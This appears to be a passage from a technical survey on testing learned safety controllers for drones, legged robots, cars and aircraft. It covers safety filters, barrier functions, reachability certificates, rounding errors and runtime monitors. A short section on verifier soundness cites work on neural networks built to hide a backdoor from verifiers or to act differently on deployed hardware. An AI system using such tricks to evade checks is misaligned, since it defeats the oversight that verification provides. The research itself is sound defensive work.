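The LiDAR model in the proof has no error term. This was a reasonable approximation for rays that were not reflected, because more than 90% of them were within 5 cm of the prediction when the car was standing still. The error for a reflected ray can be much larger. If the wall is 1 m away and the LiDAR reports its maximum range of 5 m, the reading is wrong by 4 m, and a noise bound wide enough to allow that would make the sensor useless.

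The researchers examined scans from the crashes and reproduced the pattern in simulation by randomly removing five rays around the turn. The share of safe simulated runs fell to 24% for the first controller in the table, 51% for the second 128 × 128 DDPG controller, and 75% and 83% for two of the TD3 controllers. In the exposed hallway, the same four controllers were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. The simulation put the controllers in roughly the right order. It may have overestimated the safety of the worst one, since a controller with a 24% chance of a safe run would fail ten times in a row only about 6% of the time.

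This is good evidence that missing rays caused the crashes, and it gives testers an easy experiment to run before the first physical trial. Using the fault model in a proof is much harder, because five of 21 rays can go missing in 20,349 ways and a seven-second run has 70 control steps. Even without faults, Verisig could handle only about 40 of the 1,081 rays in a full scan. The researchers also tried to train a controller that tolerated the faults, using standard methods such as adding noise to the measurements, but they did not succeed.

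Slice width predicted safety in the exposed runs better than the verification result did. Controllers that needed slices of 0.2 cm were safe in 12 of 30 exposed runs, while those that passed at 0.5 cm were safe in 52 of 70. The paper explains that a controller that needs narrower slices is more sensitive to its inputs. The gap between training algorithms was even wider, with TD3 controllers safe in 50 of 60 exposed runs and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. In the covered hallway, they were safe in 55 and 54 of 60 runs, respectively.

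### Training a safety filter against an adversary

A walking robot has far too many state variables for its safety filter to be computed on a grid, so the filter has to be learned. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains two neural networks against each other in a simulator. One controls the robot and is trained to keep it safe, while the other picks disturbances within a bound and is trained to make the robot fail. A third network, the critic, learns to estimate the value of each state in this game.

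Hsu and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated car with five state variables, for which they could still compute the true worst-case disturbance on a grid of about 91 million cells. They tested three filters against this disturbance from 395 starting states. The first filter relies on the critic's estimate and kept the car safe in 94% of runs. The second simulates the next few seconds against the learned adversary and kept the car safe in 99%. The third computes a region that contains the effect of every disturbance within the bound, and it kept the car safe in 100% with a look-ahead of 50 steps. Only the third has a proof, but it overrides the driver more often than the second.

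The second filter depends on the quality of its adversary. The simulation with the learned adversary wrongly predicted safety in 12% of the states from which the learned controller fails under the true worst disturbance. Nobody can compute this figure for a walking robot, because the true worst disturbance is unknown.

### Pulling on walking robots

*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) applied the second kind of filter to two four-legged robots with 36 state variables each. Before accepting a command, the filter simulates carrying it out and then switching to the learned safety policy, with the adversary attacking throughout. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling, the real robot carries out the command. Otherwise the safety policy takes over. In training, the adversary could push the robot's body with up to 50 N, and the robot counted as fallen if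 any part other than a foot touched the ground.

People pulled on the body of the first robot, a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40, as it walked to a goal. For comparison, the researchers also tested the unfiltered walking policy and a filter that relies on the critic's output without checking it.

| Result on the S40 | Simulated-game filter | Critic filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
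| Pulls withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Pulls withstood, up to 110% of the bound | 33 of 35 | 10 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Lowest peak force in a run with a fall | 52.7 N | 40.0 N | 41.4 N |
| Runs on uneven ground without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Falls per pull are a better comparison than falls per run, because a robot that stays upright gets pulled more often. The robot fell in 5% of pulls with the simulated-game filter, 21% with the critic filter and 63% with no filter. Nguyen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons, since nobody can pull a robot exactly the same way twice.

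All three of the simulated-game filter's falls came in runs where the measured peak force exceeded its 50 N bound. The lowest of these peaks was 52.7 N. If the force sensor can be wrong by 10%, the tolerance the researchers used to sort the pulls, the true peak in that run may have been only about 48 N, so it is unclear whether the filter failed inside its bound. The critic filter's fall at 40.0 N was inside the bound even with this tolerance.

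The pulls that the robot withstood are weaker evidence for a worst-case claim. A person chose the direction and timing of the pulls by hand and is unlikely to have found the most harmful combination. A winch that replays the learned adversary's forces would be a harder test.

The training did not include the uneven ground, so the ten clean runs there show robustness outside the bound. But in those runs the robot took 2.5 times as long to reach the goal as it did in its successful runs without a filter.

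On the second robot, a Unitree Go2, the baseline was stronger because it included the manufacturer's walking controller. The filtered robot stayed up in eight of ten runs and the manufacturer's controller in seven, a difference too small to show which is better. Both passed all five of their runs inside the 50 N bound. The filtered robot fell only in runs with peaks above 100 N and once withstood 215 N, while the manufacturer's controller withstood at most 134.7 N.

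Nguyen and colleagues also measured the largest pull that the S40 could withstand from four directions under different safety policies. The policy trained against the adversary withstood between 100.5 and 150.3 N, although they claim 150 N from all directions in the text. A policy trained against random disturbances withstood between 43 and 72.1 N, so in its weakest direction it failed below the 50 N limit. They attribute this to random draws becoming exponentially less likely to resemble the worst disturbance as the number of disturbance variables grows. Some of the maxima are only lower bounds, because the robot stepped towards the person pulling it and ten attempts produced no stronger pull.

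*MAGICS* (2024) reports a similar test of a newer training method. A Go2 whose policy had trained against forces of up to 50 N withstood pulls that peaked above 120 N during a 25-second trial. The paper plots the force over time for this policy and for an ISAACS baseline, so readers can compare how long the pulls lasted as well as how strong they were.

### A robot that jumps a gap

*Winning a Won Game* (2026) tests the same robot on a task where stopping is not always safe. The Go2 has to jump across a 25 cm gap, land safely and stay safe afterwards. The paper's filter changes the commands of an ordinary walking policy so that all three remain possible. The paper reports separately how often the robot reaches the far side and how often it also lands safely and stays up. The second figure excludes falls after crossing, which a test that ended at the far side would count as successes. An older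 filter, designed only to reach the far side without failing, often got the robot across but left it vulnerable to a fall on landing.

The paper evaluates the filter in simulation and on the real robot, and reports a significantly higher success rate than for two baselines. In simulation, a learned adversary applied forces of up to 30 N. Nobody applied a force of that size to the real robot, so the physical jumps don't test the 30 N limit. They do test whether the filter works on a machine that differs from its model in unknown ways.

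### Learning the missing part of a barrier function

In all these tests the filter stayed fixed while the world departed from its model. Another option is to use the physical trials to correct the filter. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, did this with a Segway. On the real machine, ḣ has a term that the CBF filter's model leaves out:

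*true ḣ = modelled ḣ + a(x) × u + b(x)*

Here u is the motor command, and a and b describe the effect of the mismatch at state x. Two neural networks learn a and b from recorded trials, and the filter then uses the corrected ḣ. This is easier than learning the full dynamics, because the networks only predict how the mismatch affects one number, ḣ.

In simulation, the researchers changed the Segway's mass and electrical parameters by up to 15%, while the filter still used the original values. The barrier function limited the Segway's tilt and tilt rate. The uncorrected filter let the Segway leave the safe set, but after ten training episodes, the corrected filter kept it inside.

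On the real Segway, the uncorrected filter violated its limit while following a speed profile. The researchers recorded three runs of this profile, trained the networks on them and repeated it with the corrected filter. This time the barrier function stayed above zero.

The physical test was a single comparison before and after training, on the same speed profile that supplied the training data. It shows that the correction can work on hardware, but not whether it works for other manoeuvres. The test also used a simpler barrier function that limited only the speed of tilting, so the Segway could have fallen over slowly without violating it. This made the test less demanding than the simulation, but also less risky, because exceeding the limit didn't mean a crash.

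Nobody separately measured the mismatch between the real Segway and its model, or bounded the networks' error, so the corrected filter has no guarantee to test. Taylor and colleagues say that safety degrades if the learned correction is wrong. They also assume that the real machine can be kept safe within the same set as the model. This assumption could be false if the motor is too weak, however well the networks learn.

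### The X-15-3

The X-15, a rocket plane from the 1960s, has the longest record of success before a failure in this field. It flew to the edge of space, where the air is too thin for ordinary control surfaces. The third X-15 carried an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, which kept its feedback gains as high as it could by raising them until the control loop began to oscillate slightly and then lowering them. This let one controller cope with very different air densities without a detailed model of the aircraft.

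The aircraft landed after each of its first 64 flights. On the 65th, on 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls during the climb. The aircraft drifted off its heading near the top of its path and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but a violent pitch oscillation followed. As the aircraft fell into denser air, its control surfaces became more effective and required a lower gain, but the controller kept the gain high. The aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

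If the 64 flights had been independent trials under identical conditions, they would have ruled out only loss rates above about 4.6%. More flights of the same kind would have lowered that figure without testing the controller in a spin. The gain adjustment relied on the small oscillation as a sign that the gain was too high, but that sign became unreliable once the control surfaces reached their maximum speed.

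*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) simulates the aircraft with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and with a later type of adaptive controller, whose adjustment rule comes from a stability proof. In the simulations, the later controller kept the aircraft stable after a failure that the MH-96 could not handle. This supports the view that the MH-96's adjustment rule contributed to the accident. It can't show that the later controller would have saved Adams, because a simulation written four decades afterwards includes only the failures that the researchers chose to model.

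## Errors in the certificate, the verifier and the running code

If a drone hits the floor even though every assumption about the machine held, the fault must be in the certificate or in the code that runs it. The tester can find out which by replaying the flight in simulation with the recorded mismatch. The first replay uses an idealised controller that computes in high precision, updates thousands of times a second and waits for its solver to finish. If the drone still crashes, the certificate is wrong, and so is any verifier that approved it. If the drone stops in time, the tester restores the onboard arithmetic, the real update rate and the solver's time limit one by one until the drone crashes again.

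### Certificates that are wrong between samples

Training adjusts a learned certificate at a finite number of states, so it can be wrong at any state in between. A verifier can check those states without simulating every possible flight. Wang and colleagues explain that, by a theorem of Nagumo, a set is safe for all time if, at every state on its edge, some command keeps the certificate's value h from falling. With model mismatch, the same command must work for every mismatch within the bound. A counterexample is an edge state where no single command does.

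Suppose a neural network has learned the edge of the drone's safe set exactly at 0, 1, 2 and 3 m/s, and joins these points with straight lines. Between 1 and 2 m/s, the learned edge rises by 0.6 m for each 1 m/s of speed. Under full thrust and the worst mismatch, the drone loses 2.5 m/s of speed per second, so the height it needs falls at 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 m/s. The drone descends at v, so h, its height minus the height it needs, changes at 1.5 − v m/s.

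Branch-and-bound verifiers, a common type, compute bounds on this rate over a whole range of speeds. From 1 to 2 m/s, the rate lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which doesn't show whether the condition holds throughout, so the verifier splits the range in half. From 1 to 1.5 m/s, the rate is never negative, so the condition holds. In the other half, the verifier computes a rate of −0.4 at 1.9 m/s and reports a counterexample.

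This counterexample refutes the certificate, but the drone is still safe. The straight lines lie above the true edge, v²/5, so the learned set contains no unsafe states. A drone that brakes from 0.80 m at 2 m/s drops up to 5 cm below the learned edge but still stops at the floor. A tester should therefore simulate each counterexample before deciding how serious it is. The usual repair is to add the counterexamples to the training data, retrain the network and run the verifier again.

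*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) applies such a check to a learned safety value function, because the usual training loss doesn't guarantee that the result is safe. The check uses mixed-integer programming, which can represent each on/off unit of a network with a 0-or-1 variable. A network with 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns, so exact checks can become very slow as networks grow.

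### Correcting DeepReach by sampling

For systems too large for a grid, *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trains a neural network to approximate the value function of the Hamilton-Jacobi game. The paper demonstrates the method on problems with nine and ten state variables. Training measures how far the network is from satisfying the game's equation at sampled states, and this error never reaches zero everywhere.

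Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, use simulation to correct the learned safe set. They draw N random states that the network classifies as safe and simulate each one under the network's own safety policy. If any runs fail, they set a threshold δ to the highest learned value among the failed starting states and keep only the states with values above δ. If the failed runs started at learned values of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, for example, δ is 0.07. Lin and Bansal then draw N new states from the smaller set and repeat until a round has no failures.

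For an unsafe share of at most ε with confidence 1 − β, they use

*N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1)*

With ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 75,683. The earlier formula for trials without a failure gives about half that number.

The method was tested on a car with three state variables, with training deliberately cut from 100,000 to 8,000 epochs. The correction took four rounds and raised the threshold to 0.3728. In a check of a million new states, three failed. The worst errors were concentrated around one heading, but the single threshold shrank the safe set at every heading. Grouping the states by predicted error and correcting each group separately made the safe set 35% larger.

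With full training, δ was −0.0016, so the learned set was already slightly too cautious. The correction mattered more in a problem with nine state variables, in which three cars had to avoid each other. There it removed 26% of the learned safe set.

One bad state with a high learned value can force this method to discard a large part of the set. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) therefore allows some failures and calculates the exact binomial limit on the unsafe share. It also proves that split conformal prediction gives the same result here. In the three-car problem, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed. Tolerating failures lowered the certified safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% and raised the safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81. The permitted unsafe share is 26 times as large, although the paper calls this a small decrease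 in safety.

Another option is to retrain the network on the simulated results, which also show the states it got wrong. The table gives the safe volume certified at 99.99%.

| Problem | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.80 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

The zero in the last row means that, before retraining, no part of the learned set could be certified at this level.

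None of these results supports a guarantee against worst-case mismatch, because the simulations contained no disturbance. Both papers leave worst-case disturbances to future work. A tester could add an adversary to every run, but then the result would depend on how good the adversary is.

The certified share is an average, like the coverage of a mismatch bound, and the errors may cluster at the edge of the set, where the safety filter takes over. If a set is certified at 99.974%, up to 2.6% of an outer layer with 1% of the volume could be unsafe. Testers should therefore sample that layer separately.

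Each round of the correction is another chance to pass by luck, as in an extended test campaign, but at a β of 10⁻¹⁶ this makes no practical difference. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar procedure during operation to enlarge a certified set near its edge. It treats all rounds before the last as construction and counts only the final check, on a fresh sample, as verification. It leaves a certificate for the whole procedure to future work.

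Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) change the training in *ConDR* instead of correcting the set afterwards. DeepReach penalises errors in both directions equally, so the learned value is as likely to be too high as too low, and a value that is too high makes unsafe states look safe. ConDR pushes the error in the equation to the safe side by at least a margin ε. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of the shifted equation is never above the true value and at most ε times the time horizon below it.

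The margin ε also covers some extra mismatch. At 2 m/s, the drone's value z − v²/5 changes by 0.8 m for each 1 m/s of speed, so an ε of 0.08 m/s covers an additional 0.1 m/s² of mismatch. However, this margin can make the value up to 8 cm too low over a one-second horizon.

In simulations of four systems with 3 to 13 state variables, ConDR misclassified fewer unsafe states as safe than DeepReach and a newer variant did, and had fewer collisions. But the theorem applies to a trained network only if its error is conservative at every state. Givens and colleagues acknowledge that a finite sample can establish this only with some probability.

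### Verifiers that approve false claims

A verifier is software too, and it can wrongly report that a property holds. One cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the result, and a proof in exact arithmetic doesn't cover this difference. In single precision, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

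In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) developed techniques that efficiently find inputs for which rounding errors make two verifiers' claims false. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks that exploit these errors to hide a backdoor from a verifier.

A verifier can control its own rounding errors and still give a wrong result for the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish a bound on the network's exact output from a bound on the output that the deployed hardware computes. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the hardware's operations and change their behavior accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to these networks. They also argue that bounding the deployed output takes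 significantly more computation.

These networks were sabotaged, so the result matters most to a tester who gets a network from an untrusted supplier. For a network trained in-house, ordinary bugs in the verifier are a more likely problem. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for them with small networks trained to contain counterexamples that standard attacks don't find. It revealed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The α,β-CROWN team then proposed a version for the annual verification competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Every property in that version is false, so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug.

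The bugs were in prominent verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN finished first and NeuralSAT fourth in the next competition, though their developers may have fixed the bugs by then.

A high score in the competition doesn't prove that a tool is sound. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score whenever the guess is more than 93.75% likely to be right. For most problems, nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so when a tool wrongly claims that a property holds, the organisers can penalise it only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

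The organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Now the input must meet its conditions exactly, and fixed reference software computes the output. If the output misses its conditions by up to 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used against other tools. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on numerical details.

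Rounding errors of this size are harmless for the braking drone, because an error of 10⁻⁴ m/s² in its braking changes the stopping distance from 2 m/s by about 0.03 mm. But a bug in the verifier can hide an error of any size. The tester should therefore run the verifier on networks with planted counterexamples, and search for violations while running the verified network on the actual flight computer. Any violation found there shows that the verifier's claim doesn't hold for the deployed system. If the violation disappears when replayed in higher precision, it probably came from rounding rather than a bug. Proving the property with a margin well above the rounding error protects against rounding, but not against bugs.

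### Controllers that round their numbers

Small flight computers often use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with a set number of binary digits. With eight digits after the binary point, cutting off the rest causes an error of up to 1/256. These errors change the controller, so a proof about the exact version may not apply to the one that runs.

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) describes a robot that can only drive forwards and chooses its speed v once per period T. At a distance p from a wall, it may choose any speed with Tv ≤ p, which is safe in exact arithmetic. But when the robot reaches the wall, the only speed allowed is zero, and the slightest positive error causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because small errors in later periods can still carry the robot into the wall.

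Letting the robot reverse fixes this. If the error in its speed can reach δ, it must choose a velocity v such that T(v + δ) ≤ p, where T is the period and p is the available space. With T = 1 s, δ = 0.25 m/s and p = 0.10 m, it must back away at 0.15 m/s or more.

Teuber and colleagues treat this as a game in which a "Demon" chooses a command that the rule allows and an "Angel" then chooses the error. They first check whether the rule leaves a safe command in every state, and then whether the neural network always picks one. Without the first check, a failed proof could be due to either the rule or the network.

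The main case is a cruise control that follows another car. Earlier work had proved the controller's rule safe in exact arithmetic and verified a neural network against it. The rule allowed the car to get so close to the one ahead that only full braking would prevent a crash, so it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. The drone's guarantee has the same weakness. If rounding turns its full braking command of 4 m/s² into 3.99, the drone needs about 3 mm more stopping distance than the 0.80 m it has.

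Teuber and colleagues changed the rule and proved the new one safe and robust. They then verified the network, which has more than 12,000 parameters, for errors of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration. This took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for exact arithmetic. The code they generated still needed 31- and 32-bit numbers to guarantee an error below 1.0. The actual error is probably much smaller, because the tool's bound allows for the worst rounding at every step.

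Rounding is harder to handle when a network chooses between a few fixed actions, because a tiny error can turn "brake" into "accelerate" near a decision boundary. Safety then depends on whether both actions are safe wherever the choice can flip. Teuber and colleagues verified a second cruise control, with three possible actions, for errors of up to 0.01.

They also tested two networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. Earlier work had proved these two safe in exact arithmetic, although the system's full set of networks is unsafe. Both passed under a small bounded error, but keeping the error within that bound required 42-bit numbers if every value had the same length.

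All of these results are proofs about models, and none involved tests on a real car or aircraft. The original problem with the cruise control was also a gap in a proof, not an observed crash. A tester can check a real controller for the same problem by feeding recorded sensor data to its high-precision and deployed versions and comparing their commands. If the largest difference exceeds the error that the proof allows, the proof doesn't cover the deployed version. Recorded data may contain few cases near a decision boundary, so the tester should also search for inputs where the two versions choose different actions.

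### Filters that act only at intervals

*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) explains that the continuous-time CBF condition requires the controller to compute and apply its command continuously, but a digital filter holds each command until its next update.

Suppose the drone's filter requires ḣ ≥ −20h. The drone is at 0.88 m and descending at v = 2 m/s, so h = 0.88 − 2²/5 = 0.08 m. Under the worst mismatch of 1.5 m/s², a braking command u changes h at a rate of −0.4v(4 − u), so the condition allows any command of at least 2.0 m/s². The filter chooses 2.0 and holds it until its next update, 0.1 seconds later. The mismatch reduces the actual braking to 0.5 m/s², so the drone reaches 0.68 m at a speed of 1.95 m/s. It now needs 0.76 m to stop, so even with full thrust from then on, it hits the floor at 0.62 m/s.

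If h may fall at 20h per second, holding that rate for 0.1 seconds can reduce h by 2h, twice the available margin. At 50 updates a second, h falls by only about 0.4h before the filter checks again, and the drone is safe.

A slower filter needs a different condition. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) predicts the state at the end of the period and requires

*h(next) − h(now) ≥ −γ(h(now)) + δ*

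where γ sets how much of the margin the filter may use in one period, and δ covers any dip between updates. For the drone, h falls steadily during the period, so δ can be zero. If the filter may use the whole margin, it has to keep h(next) at zero or above under the worst mismatch. The smallest allowed command is then 2.96 m/s² instead of 2.0. The drone arrives exactly at the edge of its safe set, and full thrust can still stop it.

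Another approach keeps the continuous-time condition but adds a margin, which *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) calls the controller margin. In the example, the condition would have to be ḣ ≥ −20h + 0.77 to produce the same command. A larger margin makes the filter brake harder, so the designer wants the smallest valid margin.

The third option is to accept a small violation. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that the system stays within a slightly enlarged safe set if the error from holding the command is small enough, which fast updates can ensure. As with input-to-state safety, the designer then has to place the virtual floor high enough that the enlarged set is harmless.

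Testers can detect this fault by varying the update rate in simulation. If the violation shrinks when the rate doubles and disappears with further increases, the code is updating too slowly for its safety condition. The test has to include the worst mismatch, because the same drone would stop safely without that mismatch even at ten updates a second.

### When the solver has no answer

At each update, a CBF filter solves an optimisation problem to find the command closest to the learned policy's request that satisfies the safety condition. Sometimes no command within the actuator limits satisfies it, as happens with the learned certificate with straight edges. At that certificate's edge, at speeds just below 2 m/s, the condition requires 0.6 × (u − 1.5) ≥ 2, which means a braking command of at least 4.83 m/s², but the drone's limit is 4 m/s². Wang and colleagues note that command limits make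 CBFs harder to design.

When no command satisfies the condition, many filters relax it at a penalty, like the race car's filter described earlier. The size of the penalty then decides how hard the drone brakes. Suppose the learned policy requests no braking, and the filter minimises

*u² + w × (shortfall in the safety condition)²*

The controller commands the full 4 m/s² when the weight w is 100, 3.78 m/s² when it is 10, and only 1.28 m/s² when it is 1. The last command is smaller than the worst mismatch, so the drone speeds up towards the floor while the solver returns a success status.

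A late answer can be as harmful as a relaxed one. Suppose the drone reaches 0.80 m at 2 m/s with no braking, and the solver misses one 20-millisecond update. If the old command stays active, the worst mismatch increases the drone's speed to 2.03 m/s. The drone then hits the floor at 0.57 m/s, even if it brakes fully from the next update on.

The simplest protection for the braking drone is to load full thrust as the default command before the solver starts, and replace it only if a valid answer arrives in time. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter uses the last good plan for the same purpose. A default is safe only if it works from every state where the solver can fail, so the tester should force failures by cutting the solver's time limit to zero at the edge of the safe set. The controller also has to log every relaxed constraint and late answer, because a flight can end safely despite them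 if the mismatch is small.

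## Monitoring the assumptions during operation

The tests so far cover a machine only as it was when tested. Afterwards, a drone's propellers wear, an owner attaches a camera, or an engineer retrains the policy, and the mismatch can grow past its bound without anyone noticing. A runtime monitor is software that checks the machine's measurements against the guarantee's assumptions during operation.

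A monitor can prevent constraint violations because the assumption often fails first. For example, if the mismatch rises to 2.5 m/s², the drone needs 1.33 m to stop from 2 m/s, but its filter still does not brake until 0.80 m. A monitor that detects the change and commands full thrust while the drone is still above 1.33 m prevents a crash.

### Checking the bound in flight

Fisac and colleagues built such a monitor for their quadrotors. Their model of vertical flight is

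*ẋ₁ = x₂*

*ẋ₂ = k_T u + k₀ − 9.8 + d(x)*

where x₁ is the altitude, x₂ the upward speed, u the thrust command between 0 and 1, and d(x) the mismatch. They found the constants k_T and k₀ by running the motors while the vehicle stood on a scale. The mismatch bound at each state is the 95% Gaussian process interval described earlier, which runs from d₋ to d₊.

Computing a new safe set takes seconds or minutes, so the vehicle can't do it after every measurement. In between, the monitor updates only the Gaussian process, which gives a new mean m and standard deviation s for the mismatch at the current state. It then computes the probability that the old bound still contains the mismatch there:

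*λ(x) = ½ [erf((d₊ − m)/(s√2)) − erf((d₋ − m)/(s√2))]*

The error function, erf, gives areas under a Gaussian curve. Suppose the bound is ±1.5 m/s², so the original standard deviation was 0.77 m/s². Before any new measurements, λ is 95%. If new measurements move the mean to 1.0 m/s² and the standard deviation stays the same, λ falls to 74%.

The monitor adds a condition to the filter's rule. The learned policy flies the vehicle only while the safety value V(x) is positive, as before, and λ(x) is above a threshold λ₀. Otherwise, the computed safest command overrides the policy. A threshold just below 95% triggers the override after minor deviations, while a low threshold lets the policy keep flying the vehicle when the bound is probably wrong.

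### Three flights

In the first experiment the monitor was off. The policy started with all its weights at zero, so the quadrotor went into free fall. At the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and the vehicle stopped just above the ground. After about 40 seconds the policy had learned to climb, and after 60 it roughly followed a path that alternated between 0.1 m and 1.5 m. The filter alone was enough here because its fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s² held. Its interventions slowed the learning, though, because the policy learned little while the filter was in control.

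In the second experiment, the quadrotor learned a bad bound. It again started with a bound of ±1.5 m/s², but after 10 seconds it fitted a Gaussian process to its flight data and computed a new safe set, which took about 2 seconds. The new set was too large. The measured mismatch soon began to approach the edge of the new bound repeatedly, and the monitor overrode the policy several times, which kept the vehicle away from the ground. A second update, based on 20 seconds of data, gave a smaller safe set, and the monitor didn't intervene again.

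For the third experiment, the researchers used a lighter quadrotor and a fixed bound of ±2 m/s². About 45 seconds into the flight, they turned on a ground-level fan pointed slightly upwards at the vehicle. The quadrotor used extra control effort to stay level, which disturbed its vertical motion, most strongly near the ground. Without the monitor, it struck the ground repeatedly. With the monitor, it detected the discrepancy, climbed, and avoided the disturbed region for the rest of the flight, even when its path led there again.

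This is direct evidence that a monitor can rescue a vehicle whose guarantee no longer applies. However, the paper compares only one flight of each kind and gives no figure for the fan's force, so it doesn't show how far outside the bound the monitor still works.

The fan was also a favourable case because the disturbance weakened with height. Fisac and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe if the bound holds everywhere on some surface of constant safety value between the current state and the edge of the safe set. The safest command can then keep the vehicle from crossing that surface, even if the bound is wrong beyond it. Near the fan, such surfaces probably existed higher up. A failing battery would weaken the drone at every height, so no such surface would exist.

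The local check concerns only the current state, so it does not guarantee global safety. The vehicle could still fly into a region where the error grows too quickly for it to escape. The check also assumes that the mismatch depends only on the state. When a fan starts, the old measurements near the ground conflict with the new ones and can delay detection. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that old measurements count for less.

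### Turning a proof into a runtime check

A monitor can also be derived from the safety proof itself. ModelPlex, a method Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer described in 2016, starts from a model proved safe in differential dynamic logic. The controller in that model usually allows a range of commands. ModelPlex derives a formula that is true exactly when this controller could have produced the actual command from the actual sensor readings. The formula simplifies to arithmetic that a computer can evaluate at every step.

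Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied this to a neural network that drives a car on a simulated highway. The proof covers a car that follows another one. If the follower chooses an acceleration a, its next decision may come up to T seconds later, and it must still be able to stop behind the leader. For a follower that stays in motion, the check is

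*x + v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + vT) + L < y + w²/(2B)*

The follower has position x, speed v and a guaranteed braking rate b. The leader has position y, speed w and a maximum braking rate B, and L is the length of a car. The left side is the point where the follower stops if it accelerates for T seconds and then brakes, plus a car length. The right side is the point where the leader stops if it brakes as hard as it can.

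Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², B = 8 m/s², T = 1 s and L = 5 m. To accelerate at 2 m/s², the follower must be more than 49.4 m behind the leader, measured between the same points on both cars. To hold its speed, it must be more than 40 m behind. At 45 m, the monitor therefore lets the network hold the car's speed but replaces a command to accelerate with one from a backup controller. A shield is an alternative that computes the allowed actions first and lets the network choose among them.

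This check covers the controller's commands but not what happens on the road. If the leader brakes at 10 m/s², every command can pass and the cars can still collide. ModelPlex can use the equations of motion to derive a second check that compares the observed movement with the movements the model allows. In the model, the drone at full thrust brakes at 2.5 m/s² or more, so a descent speed of 2.00 m/s must fall to 1.95 m/s or less within 20 milliseconds. A reading of 1.96 m/s means that the drone braked at only 2.0 m/s², which violates the model, unless sensor noise explains the reading.

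### What the highway simulator left out

The network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated drives without a monitor. Prebet and colleagues then ran a verifier on the network for 3.6 hours, covering the two-car case. The verifier found 14,917 regions of inputs where the network violated the proved condition, and simulations from these regions produced 538 crashes.

The problem had not shown up in the simulator because the other cars rarely or never braked, while the proof allows the leader to brake hard at any time. The researchers made the simulated drivers brake more often and repeated the drives. The table gives the share of drives with a crash and, in brackets, the average reward, which is the network's training score.

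| Simulated traffic | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% (17.63) | 0% (16.72) | 0% (17.63) |
| More braking | 99.6% (5.44) | 0% (16.47) | 0% (16.47) |

The monitor reduced the reward by about 5% in the original traffic, where the braking it protected against was rare. In the changed traffic, it prevented crashes in nearly every drive. A thousand drives without a crash rule out crash rates above about 0.3%, but only for traffic like that in the simulation.

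The simulator differed from the model in other ways too. Its "faster" command could make the car brake, because it raised a target speed that might still be below the current speed. The researchers had to retrain the networks after correcting this. They later trained a smaller network on traffic with emergency braking, and it had no crashes in 1,000 drives either. The verifier still found 11,059 regions with violations, and simulations started in those regions produced thousands of crashes.

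In some of these crashes, 181 in the original traffic and 40 in the changed traffic, the car braked instead of following the network. According to the proof, braking should have prevented them. The researchers attribute the contradiction to the simulator, which approximates continuous motion in discrete steps, so whether two cars collided could depend on the step length. They conclude that the simulator is "no reliable basis" for training safe controllers.

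### Switching among proved models

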